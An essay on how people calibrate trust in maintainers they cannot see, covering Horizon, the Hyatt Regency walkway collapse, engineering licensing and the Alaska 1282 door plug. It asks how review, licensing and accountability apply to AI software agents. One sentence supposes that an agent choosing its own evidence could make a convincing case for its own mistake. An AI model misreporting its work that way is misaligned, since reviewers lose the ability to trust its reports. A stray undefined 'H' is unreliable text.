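# How trust in unseen maintainers changes when the maintainers are AI systems

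## Why people rely on maintainers they never meet

Infrastructure consists of the systems that other activities depend on, such as water mains, power grids, bridges, telephone networks and, increasingly, shared software. Maintenance is the work of keeping those systems in order after they are built. Most people benefit from it all day but see very little of it. Someone who fills a kettle, reads the news on a phone and takes a lift down to the street has depended on water treatment staff, grid operators, the programmers who maintain the phone's software and whoever last inspected the lift. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Shapiro (1987) gives similar examples, including the water for the morning coffee and the company behind the breakfast cereal, and estimates that people enter such relationships dozens of times a day.

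An invisible maintainer is a person, organisation or AI system that keeps infrastructure working and is unknown to most of the people who depend on it. Deference is relying on a maintainer's work or judgement without checking it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the trusted party's actual reliability. People trust too much if they drink whatever a careless water company supplies, and too little if they boil all the water from a reliable one.

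For most of history, maintainers were human, and the customs strangers use to judge them developed around people with careers, memories and something to lose. AI systems now do some of the maintenance, mainly in software. Whether the old reasons for deferring to maintainers still apply depends on what those reasons were.

### Why users cannot check the work

A commuter may believe that a bridge is safe even though she has not inspected it and would not know how to. She might not understand the inspection report, and she could not tell a good one from a bad one. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that such a belief can still be rational. The commuter needs good reasons to believe that the engineer has good reasons to believe the bridge is safe. Her evidence is about the engineer and adds nothing to the engineering case for the bridge.

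Hardwig's main argument for relying on others is that relying only on oneself is worse. In a complex society far more is known than one person can learn, so if rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as more became known. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested opinions. Experts also have to rely on others. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained.

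His account has two consequences for maintenance. First, a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. A commuter may trust the city, which trusts a contractor, who trusts an inspector, but if the inspector never looked, the whole chain is worthless, however reasonable each link seemed. Second, a layperson can mostly check an expert only by asking other experts, which lengthens the chain.

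Laypeople can still have good reasons not to defer to an expert. Hardwig lists four: the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, is covering for colleagues, or has given way to pressure from others in the field. These objections matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. He also concedes that laypeople will sometimes fall for false experts, and that they have no good method for deciding when real experts disagree. Laypeople therefore judge experts largely by their motives and circumstances, which are harder to assess when the maintainer is a machine.

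Economists encountered a similar problem when studying repairs. Buyers can inspect some goods, such as clothes, before paying, and can judge others, such as wine, by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a type now called credence goods, whose quality the buyer often cannot assess even afterwards. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the standard example: new brake shoes work just as well if there was nothing wrong with the old ones, so the buyer cannot tell from using them whether the repair was needed. The paper also gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

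A single outcome is weak evidence of how well a maintainer works. A bridge that stands through the winter would probably have stood without an inspection, and a pipe can burst the week after a competent crew serviced it. Judging the maintainer takes many outcomes or a look at the work itself. Markets do not obviously fix this. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models customers who cannot judge a service before or after buying it, and finds no equilibrium free of fraud. That model covers sellers and paying customers, but most users of a bridge or a grid never chose the maintainer. For them, neglected maintenance is a likelier danger than fraud. The economist Larry Summers, quoted in Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care*, attributes the decay of public works to the fact that officials get no recognition for a maintenance project and hardly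 any blame for putting one off while they are in office.

### Who guards the guardians

Shapiro builds on Hardwig by examining the arrangements that societies make because individuals cannot check. People who depend on others can protect themselves by doing without the service, spreading the risk, dealing only with people they know, or writing a contract. None of these helps much for someone drinking tap water, and Shapiro explains why contracts fail. Nobody can write one for each of dozens of daily dependencies, and a single water plant serves many customers who want different things from it. Customers also do not know what to demand, which is why they need a specialist, and they could not watch the work to see whether the plant kept its side of the contract. They are left with what Shapiro calls impersonal trust, which is reliance on faceless, replaceable agents whose performance they cannot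 specify, scrutinise, evaluate or constrain.

People who can't check a maintainer's work themselves rely on guardians such as licensing bodies, inspectors, auditors, complaint handlers and insurers. But outsiders can judge an inspector's work no better than an engineer's, and many guardians are paid by those they inspect. Shapiro points to accounting firms that might get half their revenue or more from one client, so an honest but unfavorable report could ruin them. Some swindlers even seek out inspection, hoping for an incompetent inspector, because a pass helps them sell. In her account, people rely on trust to keep the guardians in check too. When trust fails, societies respond by adding another layer of people they must trust.

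Adding layers of control also has drawbacks. Rules tight enough to prevent abuse also prevent experts from using the judgement people wanted from them. The layers may back each other up, but when institutions depend on each other, one failure may also set off others. Still, the regress is less hopeless than it sounds. Shapiro herself admitted to generalizing very broadly, and she ended by asking why agents so rarely abuse trust when they have so many opportunities. Part of the answer may be that guardians of different kinds, paid by different people, are hard to fool or corrupt all at once, in which case their independence from one another matters more than their number.

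### Work that stays out of sight

Users also tend not to think about maintainers at all. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, studied a computer system meant to connect some 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm, and used it to develop a general account of infrastructure. One feature of infrastructure, in their account, is that it becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down, a bridge washes out or the power fails. But they also argue that a system is infrastructure only in relation to somebody's work, so a plumber pays attention to the water supply that a cook takes for granted, even when nothing is broken.

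The slogan about breakdown needs its qualification because it can suggest that people learn what they depend on through failure. *Now You See It* (2021) disputes that failure is such a good way to learn this. If a system works mainly because of its original design, a breakdown exposes something hidden. If it works because people constantly repair it, the most important thing to know about is that repair, which was happening on all the ordinary days, and a breakdown shows only when it was no longer enough. On the second view, which fits grids and software better, a public that waits for breakdowns will learn about its maintainers late and from an unrepresentative sample.

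Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and propose to change, and much of it depends on volunteers. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Meluso, Casari and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 142 people who work on it and concludes that roughly half of their work is invisible. The paper treats work as fully visible if someone has recorded it, shared the record, and left it where others can find and understand it. It also counts work as invisible if it earns too little credit, pay or opportunity. Respondents described about two in three of their tasks as hidden from everyone, or from all but one other person, and half (50.1%) as uncompensated. The exact share is uncertain because respondents were estimating their own work, and their estimates varied with the survey's framing. Those first prompted to think about visibility rated their work as more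 visible than those prompted to think about invisibility. Still, it seems safe to say that much of the work leaves no trace an outsider could read, even in a field that advertises its openness.

### Licensing, investigation and reputation

Users who cannot check maintainers' work, and mostly cannot see it, must base their trust on something else, mainly three mechanisms.

Licensing screens practitioners before they start work. A board sets the training and the examination, admits those who pass, and can revoke the licence of someone who does bad work, as happens with structural engineers. This protects the public by screening practitioners and by putting their livelihood at stake. Screening is the weaker protection. Shapiro wondered whether entry criteria can predict future misconduct with much accuracy. Both protections assume that the person who sat the examination is the one now doing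 the work, and the threat of punishment also assumes that this person would mind losing the licence.

Investigations start after a failure and explain what went wrong. Hospitals have committees that review deaths and complications, and many countries have public bodies that investigate air crashes. Unlike a licence, an investigation lets other operators learn from an accident they have not had, provided they read the explanation and act on it. An investigation needs evidence that survives the accident, witnesses who will talk, and investigators who do not answer to the party under investigation. Causes must also recur, since a finding about one control room is useful in another only if the two are similar.

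Reputation lets people use a maintainer's past conduct to predict its future conduct. This works only if the maintainer stays identifiable, word of its conduct spreads, and its behaviour stays roughly the same. Reputation may also change behaviour directly. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust* (2015) describes a survey experiment in which people who recalled their feedback scores on the auction site eBay became both more trusting and more trustworthy. Reputation helps programmers who have never met a great deal, but it is little help to water customers because they cannot change supplier. People can also earn trust over time in order to abuse it, as a contributor to the compression tool xz did before planting a backdoor that was discovered in 2024.

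### Signs of trouble

All three mechanisms are slow. Licences come up for renewal every few years, investigations take months, and reputations take time to reflect conduct. From day to day, people adjust their trust using failure signals, which are anything that lets them notice trouble before or during a failure. Failure signals differ in who can receive them.

Some warning signs are physical, such as a crack, a smell of gas, brown water or a flickering light. People need no expertise to notice them, though they may need a lot to interpret them, and only people nearby can notice them. Other signs are social, such as a complaint, a resignation, a technician who refuses to sign a form or a volunteer who stops answering messages. Meluso and colleagues note that people who do unseen work on open-source projects frequently burn out and drop tasks that many organisations rely on. Their coworkers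 can often tell beforehand that this will happen. Social signs can convey expert knowledge to people who lack it, but they depend on someone knowing something, being willing to speak and being listened to.

Statistical signals, such as a rise in repair times or a run of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), exist only where someone keeps records and compares them. No single user can see a trend in near misses, yet it may be the earliest warning. It is also the natural way to address the problem economists raise, that one outcome proves little.

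Even when people have signals, their trust may not follow them. One puzzle Shapiro left open is why people often ignore ominous failures that expose a weakness in a whole system, yet nearly panic over trivial or isolated ones.

### The Horizon case

Deference can go badly wrong, as it did with Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office installed in its branches. The software reported shortfalls that did not exist. Sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches, complained that they could not explain the missing money, but the courts accepted the software's figures. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900, and many of the accused went to prison for theft or false accounting. The complaints were a social signal that the software was failing, but each one on its own sounded like what a thief would say. Counting them would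 have suggested a fault in the software. One of Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer also applied, because the Post Office depended on Horizon, had an interest in its good name, and brought many of the prosecutions itself.

A rule of evidence helped, because English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. To rebut this presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults in a system that other people ran. An earlier rule, in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, had placed the burden on the side that relied on the computer. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the present rule was questionable from the start and rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence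 generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the rule. Computer Weekly quoted the president of the Law Society, who wanted regular review of such systems and disclosure of their technical standards and performance. Submissions closed on 15 April 2025, but in September 2026 the ministry's website still listed the exercise as a closed call for evidence and described the presumption as the current rule. Meanwhile, more kinds of machine output have been reaching the courts. The Probable Futures researchers told the ministry that these now include biometric identification and witness statements written with generative AI, and called the presumption outdated.

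### When the maintainer is an AI agent

Horizon kept accounts, and people decided what to do about them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as changing code or settings, as well as giving answers. Given a task such as fixing a failing program, an agent typically reads the relevant files, makes a change, runs the tests, checks the results and tries again. It may then submit the change or put it straight into use. A trained network, called a model, produces each step. Developers release new models every few months, and each release, called a model version, may behave differently from the one before. An operator can replace one version with another overnight while the agent's account keeps the same name.

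How much this matters depends on whether someone reviews the agent's work. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, imagine the same small repair to a program made with and without review. If a developer reads the repair before accepting it, it needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it does not. If the agent commits the repair without review, nobody may notice a subtle mistake until the program fails in use, and the agent will make the next decision unsupervised too. The user then needs evidence about how bad failures could get, how easily people could detect and reverse them, and how consistently the agent behaves. When V and colleagues compared their list of properties with two earlier accounts of what makes software agents trustworthy, only consistency had no direct counterpart in either. Their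 framework is conceptual and they have not tested it on working systems, but consistency is the property that licensing and reputation most depend on, because both assume a maintainer who stays much the same.

They also give an example of a new form of Hardwig's chain, in which one agent writes the requirements, a second designs the program, a third writes the code, and others review and test it. A developer who approved the design without rereading it line by line is relying on the second agent through the third. Later agents can treat an early mistake as settled fact, with no human reading the work in between. Hardwig's condition that some party in the chain must have the evidence still applies, but it is harder to say which one does.

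The signs of failure also change when the maintainer is an AI agent. Agents can log every command in detail, which would make their work better recorded than much of the work done by the volunteers Meluso and colleagues studied, though it is still only partly visible if few people can follow the logs. But an agent does not resign, look exhausted or complain to colleagues. Only cases can settle whether the logs make up for losing those signs. The same questions apply to each case: what people's trust in the maintainer rested on, who noticed the fault and from what sign, who answered for it afterwards, and whether any of that would have held if the maintainer had been an AI agent.

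## Licensing engineers after the Hyatt Regency collapse

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto the crowd below and killed 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year, and its guests had relied on state-licensed structural engineers they had never heard of. Licensing ought to work well in such a case, because an engineer can calculate before construction whether a walkway will hold, but nobody on the project appears to have done so.

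### One rod or two

Three walkways crossed the hotel's atrium, and the second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. Steel rods hung from the roof and passed through hollow steel beams under these two walkways, and a nut and washer below each beam held it up. In the original drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this and proposed two rods instead, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from that beam to the second-floor beam.

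When the fourth-floor and second-floor walkways hang from one continuous rod, each puts a load P on the rod through its own beam and nut. The top of the rod carries 2P, but each connection carries only P. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor walkway's beam, so the nut under that beam has to hold up both walkways, or 2P. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's legs, the load on the rope stays the same but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

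The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, investigated at the mayor's request. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) reports tests on copies of the connection and on parts of the wreckage. It gives loads in kips, units of 1,000 pounds of force. The city's building code implied that a connection should withstand at least 1.67 times its design load.

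| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips (P) | 40.7 kips (2P) |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Average strength estimated from tests | about 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Share of the expected strength | about 60% | about 27% |

The original design was therefore already well below the code, and the change made the connection much weaker. On the night of the collapse, the most heavily loaded connection carried at most 21.4 kips, of which the people on the walkways accounted for only 2.5. The rest was the weight of the structure, which the connections could barely support even when the walkways were empty. If one connection failed, the others were not strong enough to take on its load. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that poor materials or workmanship had played a significant part. They also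 concluded that the original rods would have held that evening's load, despite falling short of the code.

### The engineers' seal

The structural engineering firm was G.C.E. International. Its president, Jack Gillum, had put his professional seal on the drawings, and its project engineer, Daniel Duncan, was in direct charge of the work. The Missouri Court of Appeals described how the connection went undesigned in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Havens worked from the engineers' drawings, believing they showed a finished connection. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design it. Each relied on the other for the design, so no one had evidence that the connection would hold.

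Warnings reached the people who could have acted on them. A technician at G.C.E. who was checking Havens's drawings asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". When one of the architects asked whether the new arrangement was sound, Duncan assured him that it was, without having done the necessary calculations. Then, during construction, the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. to recheck the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

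In 1984 the state licensing board brought a complaint, and an administrative commission heard evidence for 27 days. It found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". Their main defence was that engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators. Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for what Havens's employees drew because he had no authority over them.

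The court rejected this defence. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of a project's plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed disclaimer, and Gillum had attached none. The law also exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, so if an engineer could pass the duty to them, the board would have no authority over how they carried it out. The court held that an engineer could not delegate the duty and that custom could not override the statute, so Gillum was responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own.

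The board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate to practise. The court upheld the decision, although it struck out one finding about conduct that the complaint had not charged. The court described discipline as a way to protect the public rather than to punish the engineer. The engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because their offence was neglecting the work. The written record also mattered, as Duncan testified that he had made one relevant calculation but the commission found no trace of it in the firm's files.

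### What a licence consists of

To be licensed, an American engineer usually earns a degree, passes a general examination, works for about four years under licensed engineers, and then passes a second examination in one branch of engineering. Duncan and Gillum had both met the requirements for entry, but they neglected responsible charge, the legal duty to direct and answer for the work that carries one's seal. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires involvement from conception to completion, so an engineer who only reviews drawings after others have prepared them does not meet its definition.

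Licensed engineers also take on personal liability. The Missouri Revised Statutes, under *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005), still made the licensee personally responsible for the contents of every document under the seal. Engineers who fail in that responsibility can be disciplined and can lose the right to practise. An engineer's duty to the public also comes before the duty to an employer. In North Carolina, for example, if an employer overrules an engineer's judgement and so endangers the public, the engineer must warn those affected and the regulator.

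It is hard to say how much safer licensing makes buildings. Almost everyone who designs large American buildings works under a licensed engineer, so there is little unlicensed work to compare, and collapses are too rare to reveal small differences between strict and lax states. Economists, most famously Milton Friedman, object that licensing mainly restricts entry. Members of a profession usually dominate its licensing board, and they earn more when fewer people join, so they have a reason to demand more training than safety requires. Customers then pay more, and some go without the service. Research across licensed occupations has found higher prices more consistently than better work, though quality is difficult to measure and little of that research concerns structural engineers.

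The professions have organised to answer such criticism. In 2019 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the examinations and a model law for state boards, helped to found an alliance to defend licensing in highly technical occupations, according to its committee minutes (NCEES, 2026). NCEES is not a neutral party, but the economists' objection applies mostly to examinations and years of training. It has less force against responsible charge and discipline, which do not keep qualified people out. The Hyatt case is poor evidence that licensing prevents bad engineering, since the engineers were licensed, but it does show that a seal can identify someone for a board to hold to account.

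### The attempt to license software engineers

In software, where most AI maintenance agents work, licensing barely took hold even for people. In June 1998 the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a discipline it would license. The board hoped to improve both education and practice, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a sceptical retrospective published four years later in Communications of the ACM. It asked two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help determine what an examination should test, as Communications of the ACM recounted.

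The ACM convened a panel, whose members disagreed. Some hoped that starting to license engineers would help the field mature. Most thought that the society's involvement would look like an endorsement and lead the public to believe, wrongly, that software engineers knew how to ensure safety. Communications of the ACM reported that the ACM's council sided with the majority and withdrew from work on the Texas examination.

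A national software engineering examination followed in 2013. The Texas board had developed it with NSPE and two IEEE bodies (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). Only 81 candidates took it in five sittings, and 19 people registered for the one in April 2018. NCEES dropped it after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass the general engineering examination, and many competent programmers had the wrong background for it. Probably more important, most programmers could do the same work without a licence, whereas a structural engineer needs one to seal plans.

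AI agents that maintain software have therefore mostly taken over from people who never held a licence. Requiring agents to hold one would be new both for this kind of work and for machines. The ACM's worry would apply again, perhaps more strongly, because a licence might reassure people about agents whose failures nobody can yet predict well.

### An agent as the candidate

A licensing exam tests only a sample of an engineer's work, but someone who can solve its structural problems can probably solve similar ones, and has usually picked up related skills such as noticing that a drawing looks odd. That inference is shakier for an AI model, which may have been trained on close copies of the questions, or may do hard calculations well and miss something a junior engineer would spot. The result also applies only to the model version tested, with the tools and instructions it was given. However,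 examiners can test a model far more thoroughly than any person. They could give it thousands of drawings, some with a planted fault like the Hyatt connection, and repeat the test for every new version. The result would still depend on how well the examiners had predicted what the job would involve.

Supervised experience raises a similar problem. Many copies of an agent can work at once, so they might complete more supervised tasks in a month than an engineer does in a career. But an operator who installs a new version cannot be sure how much of the old version's record still applies, whereas trainee engineers keep what they learn.

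Discipline changes more, because suspending an engineer stops only one person. If a board could suspend a model version, thousands of copies might have to stop on the same day, in organisations that had seen nothing wrong. If the copies shared a fault, the board could remove it everywhere at once, but it could also leave many systems without a maintainer. Suspending only one company's use of the model would let other companies keep using it, but would leave any shared fault in their systems. The board would also have to decide whether to treat a slightly retrained version as a new candidate or as the suspended one. It could enforce a suspension only where someone controlled access to the model, which is difficult once people have downloaded copies.

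If the purpose of discipline is to protect the public, as the Missouri court said, it does not matter that an AI agent has no career to lose, because stopping the agent still protects people. Deterrence is harder to achieve. An engineer may check a connection for fear of losing a licence, but there is no reason to expect a model to respond in the same way, so the threat of a penalty has to fall on someone who can change how the agent works.

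The duty to refuse unsafe work is the hardest part of licensing to transfer to AI agents. A developer can train an agent to decline dangerous work or report it, and an agent might raise the question about the rods more reliably than a busy technician would. But someone did raise that question at the Hyatt, and the man they asked dismissed it. An engineer who refuses to seal a plan has some power, because the employer needs a seal and another engineer would risk losing their licence by giving one. If an agent refuses, the employer can change its instructions or give the task to another model. Unless the law makes the agent's refusal binding on the employer, the duty must belong to a person with the authority to stop the work.

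### A human seal on an agent's work

American engineering bodies have so far held that a licensed human remains responsible for work done with AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), treated AI like other software and saw no need for a new rule. Licensees may use it if they review what it produces and are already competent in the subject. In a position statement adopted in 2025, the national council gave licensees ultimate responsibility, said they should check AI output independently, and asked state boards to write more specific rules (NCEES, 2025). The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), sent the statement to licensees that January as guidance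 but noted that it was not Idaho law.

North Carolina's board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which require a licensee to control the data that go into an AI program and to be able to reproduce its output without the program. The licensee must also keep records of inputs, methods and checks, which would at least prevent arguments like the one over Duncan's missing calculation. Requiring engineers to be able to reproduce the output makes sense for a beam, but it would rule out many uses where the program is valuable because it does something the engineer could not do unaided.

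The NSPE ethics case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* suggests where ordinary review falls short. An environmental engineer used AI to draft a report and a set of plans, checked the report carefully against journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory look before sealing them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans. NSPE's ethics board faulted the engineer for failing to keep responsible charge of the plans, not for using AI. It compared proper use of AI to directing an intern, whose proposals an engineer should challenge and understand before accepting.

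These positions do not fully agree. Texas asks licensees to review the output, but under NSPE's definition even a careful review after the fact does not amount to responsible charge. An engineer who reviews a design that an agent produced from start to finish might therefore meet Texas's requirement but not NSPE's. The issue is older than AI. In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an engineer had reviewed, modified and sealed plans although he had not supervised the architect's earlier work on them. The state board sought to discipline him in 2003, though nobody contended that his final plans were substandard. NSPE is still working out its view. A notice for its October 2026 event *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) describes a group gathering opinions on the use of AI, including agents, and on what it means for engineers' obligations.

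The best argument for requiring a human engineer's seal is that it keeps one identifiable person who can be questioned, can refuse to sign and has something to lose. The requirement also needs little new law, but it may not survive a large increase in the amount of work awaiting a signature.

### Signatures without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that it cannot, at least in software. The paper distinguishes authority, the formal right to approve a decision, from capacity, the ability to understand it in the time available. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been carried out but no person or organisation had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. When agents produce changes no faster than a reviewer can properly examine them, the reviewer can understand what they approve. Once agents exceed that rate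 by a large enough factor, reviewers no longer have time to do so, and review becomes a formality.

Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour per change and can examine 16 in an eight-hour day. If agents submit 160, each gets three minutes. The reviewer will probably check that the automated tests passed and click "approve". Romanchuk and Bondar think adding tests makes this worse, because each passing test is another quick reason not to read the code. Everyone can follow the procedure without understanding the change. After a failure, the reviewer can cite the tests, which may depend on the agent's own report that it finished the job.

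The paper contains no measurements and only schematic examples. It asserts that a threshold exists but doesn't estimate where it lies. It also counts a review as real only if the reviewer understands the change, although a good test may catch faults that a tired reader would miss. Still, if every change needs a person's informed approval and the number of people stays fixed, it is hard to dispute that they can approve only a limited number of changes. Reviewers may also lose some of the skill they need.

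The argument also shows that the Hyatt ruling assumed the signer was able to check the work. Gillum complained that he lacked authority over Havens's staff. The court could dismiss this because he had taken responsibility for the project and a competent engineer could have checked the connection. He had capacity in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense and did not use it. A signer facing 160 changes a day has clear authority but too little time to understand every change, so punishing that person for failing to do so would demand the impossible.

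One reply is that an engineer who can examine only 16 of 160 changes should approve those 16 and refuse to sign the other 144 until they can be examined. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that limiting output this way preserves responsibility but sacrifices much of the expected gain from automation. The law supports such a refusal in structural engineering, because the work needs a seal, but a software company can often appoint a more compliant reviewer or drop the sign-off requirement.

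Approvals may never have meant much, even before AI agents arrived. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 14 per cent of review comments concerned defects, and adds that the stored approval did not record what a human reviewer had understood. Farrag and Saber examined 121 documents about four coding tools, including the vendors' terms of service. The terms made users responsible for checking an agent's output, but Farrag and Saber found no record in the documented systems that would show a user had done so. One vendor, Cursor, documented a product that automatically approves changes whose estimated risk is below a threshold someone has set, yet its terms still made the user responsible for evaluating the suggestions. People often approved human work without much thought, so the present arrangement is less novel than it seems, but that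 is a poor reason to rely on it.

In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), Aleti, Hoda and colleagues agree that developers cannot inspect everything and propose that they review selected evidence instead, such as how a change meets its requirements, what the agent assumed and where it is unsure. Checks on the software would continue after release. This could raise H considerably. The scheme works best where an operator can quickly undo a change, so it would have been little use for a walkway. It also depends on who selects the evidence. If the agent does, it may present a convincing case for its own mistake, much as G.C.E. reported that it had checked walkways it had not properly examined.

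### Licensing the agent or the company

If a human cannot take responsibility by signing for the work, the agent itself might be licensed. Bovell proposes this in *Should AI Agents Require a License?* for agents that spend money or sign contracts. An authority modelled on a credit card network would verify the owner, make the agent traceable to that owner, and revoke the licence for fraud. Outsiders could check at once whether an agent had permission to act, and the authority could withdraw that permission quickly. But the licence would identify who answers for the agent and give little evidence of its competence. Bovell would also exempt agents that help to debug code, though a small repair to widely used software can do great damage. A scheme for maintenance would have to license agents by what they could break, and would face the difficulties with examinations and suspensions described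 above.

A related idea is to license the people who build the agents. NSPE holds that anyone who designs, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. That would put the duty to refuse on people who can change the system before it reaches its users. But they may know little about the grid or hospital where someone later installs it, and licensing them would again raise the ACM's old question of what such an examination should test.

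The remaining candidate is the company that operates the agent. It decides which systems the agent may touch, how many changes it may make and whether to replace the model. It can also pay damages, and it still exists after a model version is retired. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest a similar shift, in which someone takes responsibility for a whole batch of changes or a whole system and accepts that some changes will be wrong. But responsibility can spread so thinly inside a company that no employee feels obliged to intervene. A large firm may also treat fines as a cost of business, although losing its permission to operate would be harder to absorb.

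Missouri already combined the two kinds of licence in 1981. G.C.E. needed its own certificate, which it could hold only by naming a licensed engineer responsible for its work. That engineer was Gillum, and both he and the company lost their certificates. Regulators could likewise require a company running maintenance agents to name someone who set the limits on the agents' work and could shut them down. That person could understand and defend a limit on daily changes, or a rule about which systems agents must leave alone, without having read every change. The state boards' positions on AI do not go this far and still attach responsibility to each piece of work that a licensee seals.

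## Investigating the door plug failure on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, a panel nearly five feet high blew out of the cabin wall. The aircraft, a Boeing 737-9 that the airline had received from the factory two months earlier, was climbing through 14,830 feet. The pilots landed it 14 minutes later, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty because the passengers booked into them had reached the airport late.

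The engineers of the Hyatt walkways had sealed their drawings, so the licensing board knew whom to hold accountable. Nobody had signed for the work on the door plug, a small repair job at the factory, and investigators never learned who did it. They still explained the failure by asking what at the factory had made such a mistake likely.

### How investigators knew the bolts were missing

The panel, called a mid exit door plug, fills an opening that serves as an emergency exit on planes with more seats. Cabin pressure pushes the plug outward against 12 stops on the frame. The plug can come out only if it slides up far enough to clear the stops, and four bolts prevent it from sliding.

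The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, never found the bolts. Its investigators thought someone had probably thrown them away, according to Michigan Public (2025). The plug landed in a Portland neighbourhood. It was found two days after the accident, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

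The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), describes the physical evidence. Scrape marks on the stops showed that the plug had moved up and then out. If bolts had been in place, this movement would have damaged the edges of their holes, but investigators found no such damage. Faint rings left by washers showed that the upper holes had once held bolts.

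It was less obvious how the plug could have stayed in place for some 150 flights without bolts. When investigators took the bolts out of the matching plug on the right side of the aircraft, it did not move until two people pulled it upwards with more than 150 pounds of force. But parallel lines of dirt near the left plug's seal suggested that it had moved upwards in small steps. Boeing's engineers estimated from data on the last nine flights that the aircraft's motion had at one point reduced the plug's effective weight from 63 pounds to about 25. The NTSB concluded that vibration and flexing had probably worked the plug loose. It also attributed a pressurisation warning light that had come on during four earlier flights to faulty microchips.

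Boeing calculated that either lower bolt alone, or the two upper bolts together, would have held the plug in place. The most direct evidence that the bolts were missing was a photograph that Boeing employees texted each other on 19 September 2023 while discussing how to refit the cabin interior. It showed the plug closed and three of the four bolt positions empty. The fourth position was out of view, so the evidence that its bolt was missing is the undamaged hole. The NTSB made the main finding public within about a month of the accident, as the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing 737 Max 9 plane that lost door plug was missing bolts* (2024) reported.

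### A repair without a record

On 1 September 2023, staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, agreed to replace them, but only Boeing's staff could open the plug to let Spirit's mechanics reach the rivets. Five days later a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector found that someone had merely painted over them. Spirit later explained that the contractor had confused the aircraft with another.

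The problem went up through two levels of management. On 17 September someone warned in the factory's message system that a removal record had to be written before any removal. According to an entry the next morning, a mechanic was opening the door. Boeing's production system contained no removal record, and the company found none in its other records.

A removal record cancels the earlier approval of a part, lists the steps for reinstalling it and requires the necessary inspections. The plug had no removal record, so Boeing's system still treated it as correctly installed. On the evening of 19 September, when no door specialists were on shift, someone closed the plug without putting the bolts back. The next day, an inspector signed off the original job after confirming that the rivet paperwork was complete, which did not involve looking at the aircraft. Wall panels already covered the plug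 by then. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of deference ended with paperwork instead of someone who had inspected the plug.

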